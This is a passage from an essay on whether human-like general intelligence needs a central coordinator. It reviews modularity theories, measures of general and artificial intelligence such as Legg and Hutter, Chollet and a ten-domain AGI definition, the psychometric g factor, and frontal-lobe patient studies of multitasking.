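Many evolutionary psychologists and some philosophers hold that reasoning, planning and deciding are modular too. This view, called *massive modularity*, is the theory behind the Swiss army knife comparison. Its defenders usually relax the definition of a module. Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* (2006) defines modules by functional specialisation instead of encapsulation, and Samuels writes in *Modularity* (2026) that cognitive scientists typically use the word for a part that is "in some suitable way, distinct and specialized". By that standard a central coordinator could itself be a module, so the claim that the mind is all modules doesn't by itself rule one out.

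In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that a wholly modular mind could not get its problems to the right modules. Suppose a mind has one module for social exchanges and another for physical dangers. Something must sort incoming situations between them, and because it deals with both kinds, it looks less specialised than either module. If two more modules split the sorting, something must send situations to those, and the same problem arises.

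The cassava experiment illustrates this well. According to Cosmides and Tooby, the cheater-detecting procedures don't start until the participant has represented the situation as one where a benefit depends on a requirement. But to see cassava as a benefit, the participant has to read a story about an unfamiliar people and work out that they prize it, which takes a good deal of general understanding. In a later article, Cosmides and Tooby (2013) write that each system operates "when activated by cues of its proper domain". That is plausible for a snake, which has a typical shape, but a promise, a loan and a plate of cassava have no shape or sound in common that could serve as a cue.

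Fodor hasn't shown that a wholly modular mind is a contradiction, because the sorter only has to be less specialised than the modules it serves and could still be fairly limited. *On the input problem for massive modularity* similarly rejects his argument from principle, but accepts that there is a real empirical problem about how situations reach the right processes, which it calls "a problem for everyone". That seems right to me, since an all-purpose reasoner would also have to recognise an exchange before it could look for a cheater.

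### Modules without a dispatcher

Defenders of massive modularity have offered several ways to do without a sorter. They solve different parts of the problem.

Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, thought that Fodor's later arguments on the whole supported massive modularity. His own answer to the allocation problem, set out most fully in 2005, is competition. Many modules may start to respond to the same situation, but the brain has too little energy and time for all of them to finish. More of these resources go to the modules likely to produce more useful conclusions for the effort. This is close to the household robot whose modules bid for its arms, and it explains selection fairly well. It also goes some way towards explaining arbitration, because a competition always produces a winner, but, as with the robot, the winner may not serve the more important goal. Competition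 doesn't explain combination, since the cooking module can beat the nursing module without gaining any information about the child's sore throat.

H. Clark Barrett compared modules with enzymes in 2005. A cell contains thousands of kinds of enzyme among many other molecules. Each enzyme binds to molecules that fit its shape, changes them and releases them, and the product may then fit another enzyme. Nothing has to direct molecules to the right enzyme. Barrett suggested that modules could likewise all have access to a common pool of information, with each acting only on items in a format that fits it. A module might also label an item so that it fits other modules. Items would then reach the right modules without a central sorter, and information would be combined when one module works on what another has produced.

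The enzyme comparison is weakest against Fodor's objection, because molecules have their shapes before they meet the enzyme, while some process has to label the cassava story an "exchange". Barrett can say that a chain of modules does this in small steps, but someone would need to describe the chain. His account also does little to explain arbitration. Thousands of enzymes can work at once in one cell, but the parent has only two hands and can't nurse the child and stir the sauce at the same time.

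In *On Fodor's Problem*, Peter Carruthers argues that language combines the results of the mind's modules, which he takes to be separable and mostly encapsulated. On his account, the language system can put results from many modules into one sentence, such as "the child's throat is sore, so the sauce should be soup". When a parent says this silently, the modules that handle speech and meaning process it almost as if someone else had said it, and its content becomes available to the other modules. The cycle can then repeat, and the parent can rehearse an action as well as a sentence. Picturing the soup, for example, may prompt the thought that it needs more stock.

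Some evidence that the mind has separate tools comes from experiments by Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues. They hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, turned a toddler round until she lost her bearings, and let her search. Toddlers looked about equally often in the correct corner and in the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They used the shape of the room and ignored the blue wall. Adults used both, but when they had to repeat a stream of recorded speech during the task, they searched much as the toddlers did. This suggested that people need language to combine shape with colour. Later work weakened that conclusion by showing that toddlers do use the coloured wall in a bigger room, and so do some animals. Language may help people combine information without being the only way to do it.

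Rehearsal also gives Carruthers the best of the three answers on arbitration. The parent can imagine letting the phone ring and feel worried about the job, then imagine leaving the child and feel worse. But something still has to compare the two feelings, and Carruthers's appeal to language doesn't explain what does. Nor does it explain why the parent thinks of the phone and the child rather than the many other things one could rehearse at twenty past six. To explain that selection, he needs something like Sperber's competition.

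### Mithen's cathedral

In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), the archaeologist Steven Mithen approached the question through history, comparing the mind to a cathedral built in stages. Our distant ancestors had only a nave, a general intelligence that learned slowly. Later humans added chapels around it, such as a technical intelligence for making tools, a natural-history intelligence for plants and animals, and a social intelligence for dealing with one another. Thick walls kept the chapels apart. Then, mostly between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, people began to carry ideas from one chapel to another, which Mithen called *cognitive fluidity*.

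Mithen relied on apparent gaps in the earlier archaeological record. Neanderthals made difficult stone tools and must have known a lot about the animals they hunted, but they seemed hardly ever to work bone or antler, or to design a weapon for a particular kind of prey. Mithen proposed that bone belonged to the part of the mind that dealt with animals, and toolmaking to another. Later people made bone points and also carved human bodies with animal heads, combining ideas about people and animals.

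Mithen's dating has not held up well. In 2025 Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described a set of bone tools from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, about 1.5 million years old, whose makers shaped them much as they shaped stone. If toolmaking skill could pass from stone to bone that early, these two chapels were barely separate, if at all. Mithen could still be right that people became much better at transferring skills in this way over time.

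Cognitive fluidity is a good name for combination, but Mithen mostly describes when it appeared. Cosmides and Tooby remark that it is easier to point to examples of it than to explain what produces it. Cognitive fluidity may also make the other two jobs harder. A hunter who can use his knowledge of bison when making tools has more ideas to choose from, and he still has to decide whether to spend the afternoon working on the spear or with his family.

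### Improvising

Cosmides and Tooby themselves don't think a bundle of tools is enough. They divide intelligence into two kinds. *Dedicated intelligence* is being well designed to solve a fixed set of problems, such as how a desert ant can walk straight home after wandering in search of food. *Improvisational intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems using facts that are true only in a particular place or time. Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of a local beetle. Natural selection can't have built a mental tool for making these arrows, because most humans never had access to that beetle.

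They call improvisation an enigma and suspect that nobody can fully explain it. A mechanism can only apply its rules to a situation by treating it as one of a class, and natural selection can only build mechanisms for classes of situation that recurred over many generations. This makes it hard to explain how natural selection could build a brain that uses what is specific to the situation at hand.

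As part of their tentative answer, Cosmides and Tooby suggest that a new situation may be a new combination of old elements. The same man can be a physical object, an animal, somebody's son and a person with beliefs, and the mind may apply a different tool to him under each description. The more tools a mind has, the more ways it can see the situation and the more plans it can consider. If this is right, people should improvise well with familiar elements and get stuck when an element is itself new. Cosmides and Tooby think this is what happens.

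But a local fact can be dangerous when applied elsewhere. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true in this wood but fatally wrong three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby think the mind marks information to limit where and for what it can be used. "Bo believes that his arrows are at the camp" helps you predict where Bo will go, even if you know that a thief has hidden the arrows by the stream. Similarly, a parent can imagine a toddler reaching for a knife on the counter, and move the knife, without storing a false memory of an accident. Cosmides and Tooby call this system of markers and rules a *scope syntax*.

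This proposal is about how the tools combine information, and it doesn't obviously require a part in charge. A marker can travel with a piece of information to whichever tool uses it, without a coordinator directing it. Arbitration, or choosing between tools that disagree, gets much less attention. Cosmides and Tooby say that a mind sifts its plans by "evaluation systems that recognize valuable outcomes", but they also think that people have separate standards for perhaps hundreds of domains. If there is one evaluation system for the job and another for the child, each will evaluate the phone call, and the parent still has to choose between the results.

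### A knife has a user

Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the comparison to AI by calling a language model one very good corkscrew. This was reasonable when chatbots did little except produce text, but it fits today's broader systems less well. The early chatbot also resembled a corkscrew in that a person had to decide when to use it and what to do with the result.

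The same is true of the knife. It can't open its own blades or decide whether the bottle or the splinter should come first. Its owner does both, and the owner isn't one of the tools. We could suppose that the mind has an inner owner too, but if this owner needs all the abilities of a whole person, the explanation is circular. The inner owner could be simpler than that, just as the household robot's scheduler could choose between cooking and nursing without being able to do either. The alternative is to explain how the tools open and give way to one another without an owner. Sperber and Barrett have begun to explain how they open. It is much less clear how they would give way to one another in the right order, so that the child comes before the phone.

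## What counts as general intelligence, and does any account of it require a coordinator?

Anyone who defines general intelligence has to decide whether the definition should include a coordinator that chooses which ability to use. Some definitions are based on how many goals a system can achieve. Others are based on a list of abilities, the statistics of test scores, or how an agent decides what matters. Any of these definitions would support the thesis that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator if it explicitly included one, or if it required performance that only a central coordinator could produce.

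### One goal at a time

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat simply as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could simulate the environment, so the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1.

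An environment with a ten-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments for much the same reason scientists favour simple hypotheses. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can find K for every environment.

The agent earns its reward in each environment separately, and the formula adds up the results. Suppose one environment rewards making good sauces and another rewards taking good care of a feverish child. An agent that does well in both gets credit for both, even though it has never had to choose between the sauce and the child the way the parent at twenty past six does.

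The formula's sum does cover every environment a computer could simulate, including whole evenings with a stove, a child and a telephone, and an agent that handled such evenings badly would lose reward. But the reward in each environment is a single number, so whoever specifies the environment has already decided how to trade off burnt sauce against time with the child. The agent still has to discover that trade-off and to select and combine its skills, but it doesn't have to decide what matters. Such evenings also add so little to the sum that an agent could fail all of them and hardly lower its score. If adding the child and the telephone makes the program 100 bits longer, the evening has about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight than the stove alone.

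The formula doesn't require the agent to have any particular parts. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to earn as much reward as possible across all these environments. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has no separate modules for tasks such as cooking or nursing, so it has nothing to coordinate. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so it is poor evidence about machines anyone could build.

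### Learning quickly

Some critics think achieving goals is the wrong thing to measure. *disentangling competence and intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Legg and Hutter's definition captures general competence better than it captures intelligence. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill alone tells us little about intelligence, because a builder can give a machine almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough knowledge or practice. This is why, on Chollet's account, chess programs taught engineers so little about general ability.

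Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some refinements, his formula averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has picked up since. If two household robots start with the same knowledge and learn to nurse equally well, but one needs ten evenings of practice and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

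Chollet's scheme divides the work between an intelligent system, which produces a separate "skill program" for each task, and the skill program, which carries out the task. But producing programs is different from choosing among them. If "running a household for an evening" counted as one task, a fast learner would have to learn to arbitrate between competing demands. Chollet's definition allows such a task but leaves open whether the learner would use a coordinator to arbitrate.

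*general intelligence*, an article on the website GreaterWrong, credits humans with a "central cognitive capability" for learning many domains that evolution didn't prepare them for. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and combine them by imagining a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. However, "central" here means that the capability is useful almost everywhere, and a person who has it must still decide whether to build the dam.

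### Ten abilities and an average

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results.

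The map has three levels, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues work mainly from the middle level. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, they leave out six physical or sensory abilities and form ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and a machine with all hundred points counts as AGI. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, two language models from the company OpenAI, these scores:

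| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

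In August 2026 the definition's website still gave scores for only these two models. Newer systems had overtaken both, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging current AI.

Very few of the hundred points depend on anything like coordination. Planning is worth one point. The sample problem asks for a fourteen-day trip to three cities that includes meeting a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The test-taker has to satisfy every constraint, without giving up one goal for another. Adaptation is also worth one point. Its sample test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out the sorting rule from simple feedback and notice when it changes. This requires switching, but only between ways of doing one task. GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation.

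*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't state whether performance on request is enough. This matters for coordination because a tester who gives the machine an algebra problem and then a melody is choosing what it works on. A machine could score all hundred points this way and still do nothing in the parent's kitchen until someone gave it a task.

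On the website, Hendrycks and colleagues group the ten domains under four headings, one of which is "Central Executive", psychologists' term for a supposed controller of attention. The definition still doesn't require a coordinator, because the abilities under this heading earn points in the same way as the others, and a machine doesn't have to use any of them to direct the rest.

### An even profile

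The total also depends on how the points are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the method a "flat checklist". A machine with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage gets nine points from these two domains, and Reynolds doubts that a machine unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses very different weights. It bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement, so a machine that thinks perfectly but has no body would score 0.5 out of 1, although it could get full marks on the ten-domain test.

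Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains but replaces the plain average with a generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s₁<sup>p</sup> + … + sₙ<sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>.

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean, and a high score can make up for a low one. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, the mean is defined separately as the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight.

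Suppose one machine scores 50 in all ten domains, while another scores 99 in five and 1 in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50. The first machine's geometric mean is also 50, but the second's is about 10. If the second machine scored 100 and 0 instead, its geometric mean would be 0.

Fourati's final measure averages M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27%. Fourati used a slightly earlier set of scores for GPT-5.

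These figures are sensitive to how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% after replacing every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. A floor of 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. This adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. It may be right to reward a machine for acquiring a memory, but the size of the reward depends heavily on the number substituted for zero.

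Fourati calls an even profile "coherence", which is easy to confuse with coordination. Suppose the parent gets a third perfect device, which produces the ideal reply to any employer. The recipe-reader, the diagnostician and the reply-writer all score 100, so every mean in Fourati's family is also 100, but the parent still doesn't know whether to answer the phone. Conversely, a parent with an uneven profile can coordinate well. A parent who cooks badly, and knows it, might order a pizza and sit with the child, which makes the bad cooking matter less.

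Fourati argues that the abilities belong together. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and Fourati takes this to imply that the abilities reinforce one another. But there are several other explanations for the correlation, and one involves something much closer to a central ability.

### Why people's scores go together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He explained this with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test, and abilities specific to each test. In his model every test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, should correlate at 0.56.

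Spearman suspected that *g* was a kind of mental energy that drove many specific engines. If he was right, the mind would have something central, but it would not be a coordinator, just as a kitchen's electricity supply powers every appliance without determining when each one is used.

*g* is also the wrong place to look for a coordinator because it summarises differences between people. If everyone had an equally good central coordinator, it would produce no differences in their scores, so it would not show up in *g*. Similarly, nobody could take a test without a heart, but having one doesn't explain why some people score higher than others.

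It is also unclear whether *g* causes anything. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, report the long-standing objection that factor analysis, the method that produces *g*, can show that a common cause would explain the correlations but can't rule out other causes that would explain them equally well. They note that using *g* only as a shorthand for the correlations would avoid this problem, but *g* would then not be evidence that the mind has a corresponding part.

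Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how correlations like Spearman's could arise without a general ability. He made up test scores by throwing dice, letting some tests share some of the dice. Suppose a mind has 100 small independent elements, and each test score is the sum of the elements that the test draws on. If two tests each draw 50 elements at random, they will share about 25. If the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation is the shared number divided by the number in each test, or 25/50 = 0.5. The tests correlate because each uses a large, random part of the mind, even though the mind has no general ability.

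The pattern can even match Spearman's exactly, on average. In Spearman's model, the correlation between two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test. The same is true here. If one test draws a proportion *a* of the elements and another draws a proportion *b*, they should correlate at √a × √b. Tests that draw 80 and 50 of the 100 elements share about 40 and correlate at about 0.63. A psychologist who saw only the correlations couldn't tell whether the test-takers had one general ability or a hundred small ones.

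In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities begin independently and help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a textbook, and a child who is good at arithmetic can follow more of what she reads. In a simple case with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit, *k*, plus a fraction, *m*, of the other's level:

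x₁ = k₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + m x₁.

If the two limits are unrelated and vary by the same amount from child to child, the final levels correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). When *m* is a quarter, the correlation is about 0.47, close to the figure from Thomson's example. The model is distributed in the sense that abilities affect one another and no part controls the rest. It resembles combination, but takes place over years, and it doesn't help explain how a child decides at a given moment whether to read or do arithmetic.

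Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory* (2016) comes closest to coordination. They argue that any test item uses several processes, and that different tests overlap most in their use of executive functions, the abilities that keep goals in mind, switch between tasks and hold back habitual responses. A weakness in these functions acts as a bottleneck. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to keep two rules in mind and rotate a shape, and she has a 50% chance of keeping the rules in mind and a 90% chance of rotating the shape correctly. If the two chances are independent, she has a 45% chance of solving the puzzle, and perfect rotation would raise this only to 50%. Trouble keeping rules in mind would also lower her score on a word puzzle without shapes, so people who score low on one puzzle would tend to score low on the other.

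Kovacs and Conway's theory includes processes that coordination probably needs, and the brain regions linked with *g* overlap with those that executive tasks engage. But they propose several processes, and they treat *g* as a summary of the resulting scores, with no single ability behind it. Intelligence tests also use only part of what executive functions do. The test-taker has to keep the instructions in mind and ignore distractions, but the examiner has already chosen the goal.

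### A general factor in language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI systems, with models in place of people. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the benchmark scores of 1,232 language models and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of about 0.49. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models' scores on twelve tests and again found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. They identified a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

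In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Conway, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and reached a different result. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. So the number of factors seems to depend on the models, the tests and the method of analysis. All these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may show a different pattern.

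The objection to treating *g* as a cause applies even more strongly to AI models. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, and developers train most of them on similar text. Larger models with more training also usually do better on nearly everything. These patterns could produce a strong general factor even if nothing inside the models coordinates their abilities. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that treats AGI as what AI systems' performances on different tests have in common, concludes that the evidence better supports the term artificial "achievement and expertise" than artificial intelligence.

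A general factor can also hide a weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so this domain would add nothing to the differences between them. If every model on a leaderboard were equally bad at deciding between goals, the analysis would produce the same general factor as if they were all equally good at it.

### Agents that notice what matters

Philosophers who start from agency treat choosing between goals as more central to intelligence. Montemayor (2023), in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, describes an intelligent agent as one that ranks its needs by their value and satisfies them through its own abilities. Attention picks out the information in a situation that bears on those needs and holds back the rest. For example, a parent who is cooking may care far more about the child than the sauce, and still fail the child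 by not noticing that the child on the sofa has gone quiet.

In Montemayor's view, none of this requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as how pain feels. A machine with the right kind of attention could count as generally intelligent without feeling anything. Montemayor makes a possible exception for moral agency, which involves emotion and empathy and so may require feeling. The exception could matter in the parent's kitchen, because a machine might coordinate the evening well without caring about the child.

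For Montemayor, intelligence also depends on how the machine works inside. If two systems succeed equally often, but one merely matches human results while the other acts from its own motivation to satisfy its own needs, only the second is genuinely intelligent. Legg and Hutter would give both the same score. But requiring motivation is not the same as requiring a central coordinator. A robot that handles its owner's evening perfectly, with no needs of its own, would fail Montemayor's test even though it coordinates, and a system whose needs compete for its attention might pass without a central coordinator.

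Montemayor uses an example from *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes it is wrong to help Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but helps him anyway because Jim's dignity matters more to him in the moment than this belief does. A coordinator that simply applied Huck's stated principles would have had him turn Jim in. The example suggests that what a person notices can settle a conflict between goals, sometimes better than the person's explicit ranking would. Whether rational agents need a single ranking of their goals is a separate question.

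Helgason's doctoral dissertation gives a more practical reason to think that a machine needs attention. Many AI designs assume, often without stating it, that the machine has all the computing power it needs. A real machine has limited computing power and can't process everything, so Helgason concludes that an attention mechanism is absolutely necessary for AGI. This is a better argument for a required mechanism than anything in the performance-based definitions, and it explains why AIXI is a misleading guide. But it shows only that something must limit what the machine processes. A scheduler could do that, or an auction in which modules bid for computing time.

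Hasselberger and Lott give the most demanding account of practical intelligence. They distinguish integrating skills within one task, as when a driver steers, brakes and changes gear, from integrating a person's goals, values and projects with one another. They think the second matters more for human-level intelligence, and that it matters even when someone seems to have only one goal. For example, a person who wants to make an omelette could get money for eggs by selling their wedding ring. This would be effective, but foolish because of their marriage. Someone who chose the best means to each goal separately would have no reason to keep the ring.

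This is a strong case that coordination is part of human-level intelligence. It also counts a little against one picture of a central coordinator, in which one part stops the other activities, compares them and issues a decision. Hasselberger and Lott stress that people usually grasp what matters without deliberating. Someone going for a walk with her grandmother doesn't first work out how the walk compares with learning the piano. But a coordinator could work quickly and unconsciously, so this observation can't rule one out.

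Their account also makes human-level intelligence harder to measure than the ten-domain definition suggests. They argue that such intelligence includes good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing, and that common sense is continuous with wisdom. The man who stays in a burning house to finish his omelette may know perfectly well what fire does, but he misjudges what is important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates behaviour. If they are right, nobody can test how well a machine arbitrates between goals without taking some view of which should take priority.

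### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) challenges these human standards most directly. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and calls intelligence more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This definition resembles Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that the results add up to one meaningful number, because there are countless possible goals and environments and any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, while an equally plausible model would give it a quite different score.

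Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see no reason to treat the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the standard. Humans can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and would fail at almost everything in the deep sea. AI systems have a different structure and history, so their pattern is likely to seem strange to people. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle and still recognise objects reliably in a huge range of conditions. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which people don't usually take as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

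The argument against a single scale is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one machine does at least as well as another at every goal in every environment, and better at some, it scores higher under any weighting that gives every goal some weight. Sifakis's replacement test relies on this kind of comparison. Most pairs of systems are harder to compare because each is better than the other at something.

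Chilson and Schwitzgebel also appeal to the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different human abilities correlate poorly. This is the weakest part of their case, since psychologists have repeatedly found positive correlations between scores on different mental tests. But the argument about AI doesn't depend on his claim, because abilities can correlate in one species without correlating in every possible mind.

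If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, general intelligence has no threshold above which a central coordinator becomes necessary. A strange system might handle the demands of a thousand households at once and yet miss something any parent would notice, such as a feverish child who has stopped complaining. People are not an especially high standard either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list our inability to multitask when the tasks need deliberation among human limitations. A machine that could cook, nurse and negotiate at the same time would have fewer competing demands to settle than a parent does.

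A defender of the thesis can answer that it concerns only human-like intelligence, for which the human profile is by definition the right standard. The defender could add that poor coordination is more serious than an ordinary blind spot. A person who sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal can correct the error by measuring them, whereas someone who can't tell which goal matters now will go wrong whenever two goals conflict. That is a good reason to give coordination a lot of weight in any account of intelligence, but the machine could get the same credit for coordination whether a scheduler or an auction made its decisions.

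## What do brain injuries and brain scans show about managing several goals?

If people have a central coordinator, an injury should sometimes damage it and spare the skills it coordinates. The injured person could still cook, add up a bill and hold a conversation, but would struggle to fit all three into one evening. Neurologists have long known people like this, usually with damage to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Volle and colleagues (2011), in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, recall that the neurologist Marsel Mesulam called these patients' behaviour a "mystery" because they do well on tests of intelligence, memory, language and problem-solving but have serious trouble in everyday life.

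### Three patients and a list of errands

The best-known study of this mystery is *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), by the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess. They examined three people whose head injuries involved the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests for frontal damage.

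Shallice and Burgess then gave them two new tests. In the Six Elements Test, a person has fifteen minutes for six easy tasks: two sets of sums, two sets of pictures to name and two routes to describe aloud. There isn't enough time to finish them all, and there is no signal to switch tasks. Early items in each task score more than later ones, and nobody may do two tasks of the same kind in a row. The best plan is therefore to do a little of every task. A person who spends the whole time on one set of sums will score badly even if every answer is right.

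The Multiple Errands Test took place in a London shopping street. The patients had to buy a few things (such as a brown loaf), be at a certain place at a certain time, and find out several facts (such as the price of a pound of tomatoes). They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible.

All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. They hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions. According to *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*, patients with frontal damage can say they intend to switch between the six tasks and still switch much less than other people. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not bring them back to mind later unless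 something in front of them reminded them. A parent with this problem would go to the stove when the sauce hissed, but might forget a sick child lying quietly in the next room.

These patients are the closest human parallel to the parent's two perfect devices. Each had the skills for the errands but failed when several had to be done within the same fifteen minutes. So people who can do each task separately and score well on an intelligence test may still be unable to do several tasks together.

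Shallice and Burgess studied only three people, chosen because they had this puzzling combination of strengths and weaknesses, so their study can't show how common it is. Severe head injuries also tend to damage the brain in many places, which makes it hard to tell which damage caused the trouble with errands. And the errands might just have been harder than the other tests, in which case any slight loss of general ability would appear there first. The best evidence against this explanation would be people who organise errands well but do badly on intelligence tests.

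Frontal damage doesn't always cause the disorder. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with damage to the right frontal lobe who, nine years later, did about as well as healthy people on standard tests and reported no problems at work or at home. (Gage was an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848.) E.L.'s case suggests that the exact location of the damage matters.

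### Larger groups

*Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Tranel and colleagues, 2007) tested patients whose injuries were stable and confined to known places, mostly after strokes or operations on benign tumours. The study focused mainly on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the frontal lobes, near the midline. Everyone did a version of the Six Elements Test and then tried to complete eleven errands at a shopping mall.

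| Group | Tasks attempted, out of six | Errors in the mall |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage (9 people) | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage (8) | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain (17) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage (20) | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The ventromedial group made more than twice as many errors in the mall as healthy people, although it did no worse than the other patients on conventional tests of executive functions such as switching between tasks. This gives Shallice and Burgess some support, but the differences on the Six Elements Test could easily have been due to chance. In the mall, the ventromedial group made significantly more errors than healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, but not significantly more than the other patients with frontal damage. Tranel and colleagues think neither test is good enough to diagnose an individual.

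Patients' IQs did not correlate significantly with their results on the two tests. But with 34 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so a modest one could have gone undetected. Scores on the conventional executive tests did correlate moderately with several of the results.

Damage to different brain areas may disrupt different parts of multitasking. In *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, Burgess, Veitch and colleagues (2000) gave a multitasking test to 60 people with brain damage and 60 healthy people of similar age and IQ. They scored separately how well each person learned the rules, made a plan, followed it and remembered what they had done. Poor planning was associated with damage to the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe. Breaking the rules and failing to switch tasks were associated with damage nearer the midline and the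 front tip of the left frontal lobe. In a small study in the proceedings of the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with left frontal damage could plan their approach to the six tasks but then broke the rules, which fits this division.

Even switching between tasks seems to involve separate processes. Shallice, Stuss and colleagues (2008) found that damage high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes made people slow to change tasks, while damage on the outer left side made them slow to learn the tasks in the first place. In *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, Badre and Desrochers (2019) conclude that control is not a single faculty and that two patients may fail the same test for different reasons.

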